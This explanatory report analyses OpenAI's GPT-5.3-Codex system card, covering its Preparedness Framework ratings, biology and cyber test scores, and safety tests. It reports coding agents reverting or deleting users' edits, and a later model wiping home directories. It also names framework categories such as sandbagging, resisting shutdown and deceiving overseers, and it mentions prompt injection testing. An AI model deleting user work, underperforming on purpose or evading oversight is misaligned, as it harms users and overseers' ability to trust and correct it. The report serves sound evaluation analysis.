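# The GPT-5.3-Codex system card: OpenAI's safety evaluations and how outsiders judged them

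## What OpenAI released and the framework it was judged by

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5.3-Codex, an artificial intelligence model for programming, on 5 February 2026. The model works as an agent. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the model reads and edits files, runs commands and checks the results until it finishes or gives up, which can take hours. It acts through a harness, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. OpenAI uses the name Codex for both its line of programming agents and the apps in which people use them.

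*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement, describes the model as combining the coding skill of GPT-5.2-Codex with the broader reasoning of GPT-5.2. The gains over GPT-5.2-Codex were uneven. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software-engineering problems in four programming languages, the score rose only from 56.4 to 56.8 percent. It rose from 64.0 to 77.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line, and from 38.2 to 64.7 percent on OSWorld-Verified, which tests use of a visual desktop. Command-line skill matters a lot for the safety tests because much of an attack on a computer network consists of typing commands and reading the output. GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI trained directly to find software vulnerabilities.

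On launch day, paid ChatGPT users could use the model in the Codex app, at the command line, inside code editors and on the web. OpenAI withheld API access, which lets outside developers build a model into their own software, and said it was working to open it safely. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, linked the delay to the company's security worries, because API access would have let customers automate the model at scale.

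API access did follow, but OpenAI gave notice on 1 October 2026 that it will shut off API access to GPT-5.3-Codex on 1 April 2027, and it recommends a GPT-6 model as the replacement. On the company's forum, users complain in a thread headed *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset…* that they can now use the older model only by paying API prices. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, described the newly released GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The February launch of GPT-5.3-Codex still matters because it was the first for which OpenAI switched on the safeguards it reserves for models with dangerous cybersecurity skills.

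OpenAI released the model with a system card, its report on the model's safety tests, risk ratings and safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require. It commits OpenAI to disclosing, for each major deployment, the scope of its testing, the results in each category of dangerous capability, its reasons for deploying, and any other context that determined the decision. If a model is beyond the framework's High threshold, OpenAI must also publish information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or its intellectual property.

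A system card is therefore a company's partial public account of its own decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes test designs, scores and conclusions, but not the internal reports behind the decision. OpenAI describes the part on cybersecurity safeguards as a public summary of a longer document, with details that might help an attacker left out. The card also covers ordinary product safety issues outside the framework, such as whether the model refuses forbidden requests or deletes a user's work.

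### What the Preparedness Framework measures

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, applied to the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document explaining how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework itself would have to evolve.

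Version 2 of the framework focuses on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI chose this high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it leaves lesser harms to the rest of its safety work. This affects how to read the system card, because a model could help a petty criminal write better phishing emails without being flagged under the framework.

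OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which capabilities to watch most closely. There must be a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm. Tests that closely track the potential for that harm must exist or be possible to build. The harm must be severe. It must be "net new", meaning that the same actor could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet the criteria, and OpenAI calls them Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in version 2 because it judged that persuasion did not fit the criteria.

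A second list holds the Research Categories, five areas that could contribute to severe harm but for which the threat models or the tests are still immature:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without human direction;
- sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources;
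- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in safety code;
- nuclear and radiological capabilities.

These have no High or Critical thresholds, but they can still require OpenAI to act. If a model sandbags, for instance, OpenAI is supposed either to find a test that overcomes the behaviour or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. Long-range autonomy mattered most for GPT-5.3-Codex, because it figured in a dispute over when the framework requires protection against a model that acts against its developer's intentions.

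Each Tracked Category has two thresholds. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical capability if it opens a new kind of route without ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help novices, people with only a basic technical background, create known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel agent, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. Earlier drafts of the policy also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped because they played no part in its decisions.

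The thresholds also differ in when they require safeguards. For a High model, OpenAI must have security controls against theft or tampering during development and adequate safeguards in place before deployment. For a Critical model, the safeguards must already work during development, even if OpenAI plans no release, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rules in the summer of 2026. In August, it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and said that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections.

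The requirements that come with a High rating also differ by category. In biology, High requires both security controls and safeguards against misuse, while in self-improvement it requires only security controls. Cybersecurity has the longest list of requirements, and one of them, about misalignment and internal use, later became the subject of a dispute.

### From a test score to a decision

A frontier model that OpenAI plans to release goes through the framework in stages, starting with automated tests. OpenAI calls these scalable evaluations because it can rerun them quickly for every launch. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance at which the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. For the cybersecurity tests, OpenAI calls this a canary threshold in the system card. If a model scores above it, the company no longer assumes that the model is below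 the High capability level.

Reading the scores takes a little vocabulary. A rollout is one complete attempt by a model at a task, from the first instruction to success or failure. Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so testers run several rollouts and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

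pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 10 percent chance of solving it in a single attempt (pass@1) and about a 72 percent chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts (pass@12). OpenAI used pass@12, from 16 rollouts per problem, to measure the model's peak ability on hacking puzzles. It used pass@1, over three rollouts, to test whether the model could exploit web applications consistently. Pass@12 is more relevant when an attacker can retry unnoticed, and pass@1 when the attacker must avoid detection.

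The tests are meant to approximate what a determined adversary could get out of the model. OpenAI therefore commits to running them at the highest capability settings, with the best harness available and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It treats the results of any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, since people keep finding ways to get better performance from a model after release. Success on a task proves that the model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different harness or more tries. Ratings based on low scores are therefore less certain than those based on high scores.

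Staff compile the results, with any observations that affect their interpretation, into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or, if the scores stayed under the indicative thresholds, that it has not. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which may mean expert red-teaming (simulated attacks by specialists), laboratory studies or an assessment by an outside organisation. The group is to weigh all the available evidence, including how sound the tests are, so no score automatically determines the outcome. This leaves room for judgement in both directions, and an outsider who sees only the card has limited means of checking how OpenAI used that judgement.

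Once a model counts as High, the Safeguards Report sets out how severe harm could occur in that deployment, which safeguards address each path, how well they work and what risk remains. OpenAI considers harm from malicious users separately from harm by a misaligned model. For malicious users, it can argue that the model resists attempts to extract the dangerous capability, that monitoring will catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it can argue, among other things, that the model lacks the autonomy to do severe harm by itself, or that reliable oversight would stop it. OpenAI can reuse safeguards from one launch to the next, as it did with its biology safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

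SAG then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard for which the framework sets no numerical threshold. It weighs the model's capability, the threat, the evidence for the safeguards and the baseline risk from comparable models that other companies have already released. It can recommend deployment, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

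SAG's recommendations are only advice. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI states that its leadership can also decide without SAG's participation and that SAG has no power to "filibuster". The leadership appoints SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. Nobody outside the company has a vote at any stage. Employees can request a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendations, and can report suspected violations of the policy.

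### The three ratings

For GPT-5.3-Codex the process ended in a different position in each Tracked Category.

| Tracked Category | Rating | Ground that OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Treated as High | Same treatment and safeguards as for other models in the GPT-5 series |
| Cybersecurity | Treated as High, for the first time | Precaution: OpenAI could not rule out that the model reaches the threshold |
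| AI self-improvement | Below High | Test results allowed OpenAI to rule High out |

OpenAI wrote in the card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity, but was "treating" it as High because it could not rule out the possibility. OpenAI was less careful in its announcement the same day, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model "we classify as High", though it also mentioned a precautionary approach. Sam Altman, the chief executive, went further in a post that Goldman quoted, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The wording doesn't affect the safeguards, since OpenAI gives a model it treats as High the same protections as one that is High. But the card's claim about what the model can do is much weaker than the other two, and it is the claim that the published test results have to support.

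## Biology, disallowed content and destructive actions

The biology and chemistry rating needed the least justification of the three because OpenAI carried it over from earlier models. In July 2025, ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks for users, became the first OpenAI product rated High for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI then treated the GPT-5 series the same way.

OpenAI still ran and published four tests for GPT-5.3-Codex. Because the rating was already in place, their main use was to show whether the new model knew much more than its predecessors. All four concern biology, so the chemical half of the rating has no published test of its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a month later, explains that the company puts biological tests first because biological threats could do more harm than chemical ones, and that it uses the results as indicators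 for the whole category.

| Test | Task | Human benchmark | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that specialists rarely write down | 80% (expert consensus) | Above the benchmark only if refusals count as successes |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 short-answer questions on errors in published lab procedures | 54% (expert consensus), 42% (median expert) | Below both |
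| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions on failed experiments | 22.1% (median expert) | Above the benchmark; GPT-5.2-Codex scored highest |
| TroubleshootingBench | Three short-answer questions on each of 52 lab procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Similar to GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2-Thinking |

A model can do well on such questions because it saw the answers in training, so three of the tests use unpublished material. OpenAI wrote the tacit knowledge questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and never released them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied the virology questions and kept them private. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used in their own labs. They changed several steps in any published procedure, then added realistic mistakes for the model to find.

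ProtocolQA is the exception, since it builds on a public set of questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. OpenAI changed them from multiple choice to short answer, which makes guessing harder, and ran GPT-5.3-Codex without web access. *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) reports that OpenAI let GPT-5.2-Codex browse, but blocked certain sites and checked the attempts for cheating. Removing web access gives a better measure of what the model knows, but a real user would have the web, so the below-expert result is a little less reassuring than it looks.

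The human benchmarks come from small groups, with 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench, where the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people. They also compare the model with experts, while the High threshold concerns help to novices. A model that troubleshoots worse than a scientist with a doctorate may still know far more than a beginner, so the ProtocolQA result is weak evidence against a High rating. The virology result doesn't prove that a High rating is warranted, because answering questions about a failed experiment is easier than guiding an untrained person through a successful one.

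### Why a refusal counts as a success

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology questions or to give a "safe completion", a partial answer that leaves out the hazardous part. Both responses can make a model appear to know less than it does on a knowledge test. On the tacit knowledge test, GPT-5.2-Thinking, the general reasoning model, refused or gave a safe completion on 30 percent of the questions, compared with 8.3 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex, 6 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.1 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. Every model stayed below 4 percent on the other three tests. OpenAI attributes an apparent dip in GPT-5.2-Thinking's score to the model's refusals.

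When OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers. A model that answers a share *s* of the questions correctly and refuses a share *r* therefore scores *s + r*, which assumes it knew every answer it withheld. If it knew none of them, its true score would be *s*. Counting refusals as correct adds almost nothing to GPT-5.2-Codex's score but adds 30 percentage points to GPT-5.2-Thinking's.

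OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.4 card that GPT-5.3-Codex beats the 80 percent expert consensus only if refusals count as successes. Since the model's refusal rate was 8.3 percent, its score with refusals counted as failures must lie between roughly 72 and 80 percent. That range fits the earlier cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gives 77 percent for that model, GPT-5.2-Codex scored four points lower, and OpenAI describes GPT-5.3-Codex as similar to GPT-5.2-Codex.

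The rule probably overstates what GPT-5.3-Codex knows. GPT-5.2-Codex answered nearly every question and still got about a quarter wrong, so a similar model would be unlikely to have been right on every question it refused. But for a safety threshold, overestimating knowledge is better than underestimating it, because a clever prompt can often get round a refusal and draw out what the model knows. The rule also compensates for a gap in the testing. The framework calls for a version that almost never refuses, and a refusal rate of 8.3 percent is somewhat high for that.

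Counting refusals as successes doesn't work when a model refuses everything. In November 2025 OpenAI had a fifth biology test, which required long written answers, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused all of it. The model would get a perfect score under this rule, but the score would give no information about the model. OpenAI left the test out of its December and February cards.

Later models have kept the High rating in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports the same four tests and adds others, including outside assessments by SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The biology results for GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, all came from OpenAI itself. According to Notebookcheck, GPT-6 Astra also stayed at High, although its cybersecurity rating rose to Critical.

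### Disallowed content

OpenAI also checks its models for output that its usage policies forbid, whether or not the harm would be large enough to fall under the framework. The test conversations are modelled on difficult cases from real use, and OpenAI built them after its models scored close to the maximum on an older set. The score is the share of answers that contain nothing forbidden. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong.

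OpenAI's verdict is that GPT-5.3-Codex performs on par with or close to GPT-5.2-Thinking. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the card, reprints the scores for 11 categories, and its GPT-5.2-Thinking figures match those OpenAI published again in March for the categories the two share. GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher in five categories, by 0.007 at most, and the same in two. It scored lower in the other four, and by more:

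- hate, from 0.979 to 0.936;
- abuse, from 0.810 to 0.770;
- violence, from 0.909 to 0.873;
- extremism, from 1.000 to 0.978.

The model had a perfect score on biological weapons but only 0.864 on chemical weapons, so about one answer in seven to those hard prompts broke the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says the company runs this benchmark on the model alone, without the safeguards that surround it in actual use.

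OpenAI does not believe these chat tests reflect the real-world risk of a coding model, which it does not intend for conversation. That is reasonable, since an agent with access to files and a command line can do damage without writing anything offensive. But this makes tests suited to an agent more important, and the February card includes few of them. In November, OpenAI had tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page or a code file. The model ignored the planted instructions every time. The baseline and model-specific safety tests for GPT-5.3-Codex do not include a prompt injection test.

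OpenAI later published the model's results on two more agent tests in the GPT-5.4 system card. One covers how a model handles users' work in long sessions. The other checks whether a model asks the user to confirm risky steps while operating a computer. On the second test, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.99 for both financial transactions and high-stakes messages, and 0.91 for confirmations in general, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.2-Thinking.

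### Deleting the user's work

The agent test that OpenAI did include in February covers actions that destroy work. Telling an agent to "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" may lead it to permanently delete files or overwrite a project's shared history. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt such actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. For example, an agent that finds a file has changed may restore its own version and erase the user's edits.

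To train out this behaviour, OpenAI added a simulated user to the model's reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results on tasks. The simulated user made edits that conflicted with the model's work, and the model earned a reward if it finished without reverting them. OpenAI also instructed the model, in the command-line version of Codex, to check with the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

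The first score column below shows how well each model preserved such edits and avoided destructive actions in OpenAI's test. The other two come from a harder test that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.4 Thinking, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long session without undoing the user's.

| Model | Destructive actions avoided | Long session: user's work preserved | Long session: own changes perfectly undone |
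|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex failed 12 percent of the time on the original test, half its predecessor's rate of 24 percent. That is a real gain, but 12 percent is still high when a failure means lost work. If that rate held in daily use and conflicts were independent, a user who ran into five of them would have a 47 percent chance of losing something (1 − 0.88⁵). The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI sets up the conflicts in the test to trip the model up.

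It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the training. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 0.75 and 0.76, described the same simulated user in nearly the same words. The extra instructions at the command line were new in the February card. In July OpenAI disclosed that it had run its earlier tests, and deployed the models, with additional cautionary prompting. The 0.88 may therefore reflect both the model and its instructions, so a developer who used the model in different software could not rely on getting the same result.

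A model can also avoid overwriting anything by doing very little. The July card has a second score that counts a run only if the model also completes the task correctly. This requirement lowers GPT-5.5's score from 0.88 to 0.44. OpenAI has not published the stricter score for GPT-5.3-Codex.

In long sessions, GPT-5.3-Codex kept the user's work intact in only 8 percent of cases, less than half the rate of GPT-5.2-Codex. Its training had rewarded it for leaving the user's edits alone, which is easier than working out, hours into a task, which changes are its own. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Thinking specifically to tell its own changes from the user's, and the share rose to 53 percent.

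### The default sandbox

As a safeguard beyond the model's own behaviour, Codex by default runs the model's commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what they can reach. In the cloud, the sandbox is a separate container on OpenAI's servers. On a user's machine, Codex uses isolation features of macOS, Linux or Windows. The default settings block network access and confine edits to the current project folder. Blocking the network makes prompt injection much less likely because the agent reads less text from strangers. It also makes it harder for a hijacked agent to send data out.

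Users can loosen both limits. OpenAI launched the cloud version without network access, but users wanted agents that could, for example, install missing software packages. They can now allow internet access for each project, either to a list of approved sites or to the whole internet. If a command fails inside the sandbox on their own machine, they can approve running it outside.

The sandbox protects the rest of the computer much better than it protects the project, because the agent has permission to change the project folder. A user's unsaved experiments and half-finished edits are usually in that folder, so protecting them depends on the model's training, its instructions and backups.

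In July 2026, The Decoder reported that a later model, GPT-5.6, had deleted users' files in what OpenAI called "a handful" of cases. These users had switched on full-access mode, which removes the sandbox, and the model wiped the user's home directory while trying to redefine the setting that points to it. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes how the investor Matt Shumer, who acknowledged using that mode, lost almost all the files on his Mac. OpenAI responded by steering users towards safer permission settings and adding safeguards. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions.

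## The three cybersecurity tests OpenAI ran

Test scores mattered much more in cybersecurity than in biology, where OpenAI had carried the High rating over from earlier models. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI gave that as its reason for treating the model as High.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model has High cybersecurity capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI names two ways a model could do so, either of which is enough. It could automate a complete attack against a reasonably hardened target, meaning a system whose owner has taken sensible precautions. Or it could automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, meaning software flaws that are of real use to an attacker.

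Attackers can already break into companies and find software flaws, but the work takes skilled people and time, which limits how many attacks they can carry out. OpenAI worries that a model without those limits could make many more attacks possible and upset the current balance between attack and defence. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group recommended in November 2025 exploring whether the company should consider routes to this harm beyond the two in its framework.

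It is hard to test directly whether a model would upset that balance, so OpenAI studied past incidents in which attackers caused severe harm by either route. It concluded that all of them had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits (methods of taking advantage of a vulnerability), automating an attack from beginning to end, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or stay hidden. OpenAI did not name the incidents in the system card. Since November 2025, it has used one test for each skill.

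| Skill | Test | Scoring | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering exploits | Professional capture-the-flag | pass@12, from 16 attempts at each puzzle | Same as its successor | Same as its predecessor |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench | pass@1, over three attempts at each application | 87% | 90% |
| End-to-end attacks | Cyber Range | Share of scenarios solved at least once in 16 attempts | 53% | 80% |

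OpenAI calls excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, because a model with strong scores might still fail against a hardened target. Missing a threshold on any test counts as a reason to place a model below High, but passing all three means only that OpenAI can no longer rule High out.

The main danger with such a filter is that it clears a model it should have caught, because a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. OpenAI's December decision to place GPT-5.2-Codex below High therefore deserves as much scrutiny as its decision to treat the next model as High.

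The system card's text gives no numerical threshold for any of the tests, so an outsider can't tell how far GPT-5.3-Codex exceeded the thresholds or whether OpenAI changed them between releases.

### Professional capture-the-flag

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The format suits automated testing because retrieving the flag proves that the attack worked. OpenAI chose publicly available challenges in web applications, cryptography, reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code) and attacks on running programs, plus a miscellaneous group. An in-house expert sorted them by whether they required high-school, college or professional skills.

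OpenAI used to report all three levels but now reports only the professional one, because its models have improved so much. A professional challenge must require at least two linked exploitation steps and must not be solvable by copying a textbook example. The model works at the command line of a Linux computer with common attack tools already installed.

OpenAI reports pass@12 from 16 attempts at each puzzle. The standard way to estimate pass@k from *n* attempts, of which *c* succeeded, is

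pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. For 16 attempts with a single success, 455 of the 1,820 possible groups of 12 leave the success out, so the model scores 1 − 455/1,820, or 0.75.

| Successes in 16 attempts | Success rate | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
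| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 6% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.99 |
| 5 or more | 31% or more | 1.00 |

A model that solves a puzzle once in 16 tries gets three-quarters of the credit, and one that solves it five times gets the same score as one that solves it every time. OpenAI also writes that it records the metric "over the best set of rollouts" but does not explain the phrase. If it means OpenAI picks the 12 most successful attempts, a single success would get full credit. On either reading, the score depends much more on whether a model can ever solve a puzzle than on how often it does.

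GPT-5.3-Codex scored the same as GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI took to mean that peak performance had not materially changed. That is a fair reading, but the new model may still have been more reliable, because a model that went from solving a puzzle in two of 16 attempts to solving it in all 16 would gain only 0.05 on that puzzle.

There is some evidence that it was. OpenAI's launch announcement listed 77.6 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 67.4 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex on "Cybersecurity Capture The Flag Challenges", but didn't explain how the challenges were scored. These numbers almost certainly come from a different measure or a different set of puzzles. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* gives 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex as stronger than that model on the professional set, which doesn't fit with a score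 of 67.4 percent. If the announcement counted single attempts, both results could be right, because the new model could be solving much the same puzzles as the old one, but more often.

Scores had risen quickly before February. Infosecurity Magazine reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025, three months before GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 76. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes three large jumps in a row, the last with GPT-5.2-Codex, and attributes much of the improvement to compaction. This technique lets a model continue coherently after it has filled its context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. Attacks produce long logs that fill the window quickly. GPT-5.3-Codex also uses compaction but did not produce a fourth jump. Higher scores were still possible, and GPT-5.5 reached the test's ceiling in April 2026.

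OpenAI acknowledges that these puzzles test isolated technical skills along scripted attack paths. They leave out most of what turns a single break-in into a campaign, such as coordinating many steps, deceiving people, hiding among normal activity and adapting when defenders respond. Unlike most of OpenAI's biology questions, the puzzles are also public, and players often publish their solutions, so a model may have been trained on some of the answers.

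### CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench is a public benchmark named after the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, the standard catalogue of known security flaws. The model has to find and exploit real vulnerabilities in copies of free and open-source web applications, such as online shops, content-management systems and monitoring tools. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because it had technical trouble moving the rest to its own systems. It also ran 34 in November and December, so the gap is unlikely to distort comparisons between models. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent, but its score on all 40 could have been anywhere from about 77 percent, if it failed the missing six, to about 92 percent, if it solved them.

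OpenAI used the harder of the benchmark's two modes, "zero-day", which gives the model only a general description of the task. The other mode, "one-day", gives it a description of the vulnerability. OpenAI also withheld the source code, so the model had to probe each application from outside, as a remote attacker would.

Even so, OpenAI's security experts consider the vulnerabilities relatively straightforward. The test measures whether a model can do fairly easy things every time, because failed attempts cost an attacker money and generate the repeated suspicious traffic that detection systems look for. OpenAI therefore reports pass@1, averaged over three attempts at each challenge.

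GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2-Codex 87 percent. Each model attempted each of the 34 challenges three times, for a total of 102 runs, so the scores correspond to 92 and 89 successes, a difference of three runs.

The gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex is well within sampling error. If the runs are independent, each score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Two equally capable models would then differ by at least as much as these two did about half the time. The three attempts at each challenge are in fact related, because some applications are harder than others, but the gap is still weak evidence. It could come entirely from one application that GPT-5.3-Codex broke into three times and GPT-5.2-Codex never did.

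OpenAI is cautious about the difference, calling the two models comparable and the lower error rate "a potential indicator" of High capability. But in its December card, OpenAI cited inconsistency to explain why GPT-5.2-Codex was not High, writing that a pattern of mistakes, "even occasional ones", is incompatible with attacks at the scale that defines High capability. Neither model meets that standard if it is taken literally. GPT-5.3-Codex failed ten of its 102 runs, on vulnerabilities that experts considered straightforward. An attacker who needed ten successes in a row would get them 35 percent of the time at a 90 percent success rate and 25 percent of the time at 87 percent.

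So CVE-Bench gives little support for classifying the two models differently. OpenAI could just as reasonably have treated GPT-5.2-Codex as High in December, as a precaution. In OpenAI's defence, models close to any threshold will sometimes land on either side by chance. OpenAI had also said in December that it was already planning as though each new model could be High, and GPT-5.2-Codex did much worse than its successor on Cyber Range.

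By then, the benchmark distinguished much less clearly between OpenAI's models. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came a close second to GPT-5.2-Codex, and in April OpenAI described GPT-5.5 as only slightly better than earlier models. OpenAI also cautioned that flaws in web applications are generally less useful to an attacker than flaws in operating systems, especially in the kernel, the core program that controls a computer. A high score on web applications is therefore only limited evidence about the overall danger.

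### Cyber Range

Cyber Range is OpenAI's own test and the most realistic of the three. The model enters an emulated network with an abstract goal. To reach that goal, it has to plan, find the kinds of weaknesses and configuration mistakes that occur in real networks, and link them together. A typical scenario might begin with a vulnerable web application and require the model to steal login details and move from machine to machine.

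OpenAI introduced the test in April 2025 with two scenarios and has kept adding more, reaching five in August, nine in November, eleven in December and fifteen in February. The Safety Advisory Group recommended in November making the cybersecurity tests harder, and some of the four scenarios added for GPT-5.3-Codex involve evading defences or attacking the network's infrastructure. The table separates the four new scenarios from the older eleven and includes two later models for comparison.

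| Model | Older scenarios solved (of 11) | New scenarios solved (of 4) | Total (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 | 9 (60%) |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 7 | No results | 7 (47%) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 | 8 (53%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 12 (80%) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10 | 1 | 11 (73%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 3 | 14 (93%) |

In a footnote to the March card, OpenAI called the 47 percent for GPT-5.2-Thinking a lower bound because it had not fully tested the model on the newest of the 15 scenarios. Limited testing suggested that the model would probably fail those, so OpenAI counted them as failures. On the 11 scenarios with results, the model solved 64 percent.

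GPT-5.3-Codex has the best total of any model up to February, but the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. It solved five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already solved two of those in the December tests, so on those two the new model only matched an earlier one. On the older scenarios, it beat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had placed below High, by one. The clearest sign of progress is that it solved three scenarios no earlier model had solved, two of which were new.

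GPT-5.2-Codex solved a scenario called Leaked Token, which GPT-5.3-Codex failed. But the older model used a route that OpenAI hadn't intended, and OpenAI closed that route before testing the newer one. OpenAI doesn't say whether it retested GPT-5.2-Codex on the repaired version. If it carried over the old result, the comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also writes in the February card that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved Leaked Token, but this appears to be a mistake, because its tables record a failure for that model.

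### What a pass means

A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model with a 10 percent chance of success in each attempt has about an 81 percent chance of passing (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Even a 4 percent chance per attempt gives it a nearly even chance of passing. An 80 percent score on Cyber Range therefore means that the model succeeded at least once in four out of five scenarios. The share of individual attempts that succeeded could be much lower.

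A failure also doesn't prove that a model can't complete a scenario, because a model that fails all 16 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 17 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Chance may help explain why GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios that its predecessor had passed. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of successes in each scenario, but the card lists only passes and failures.

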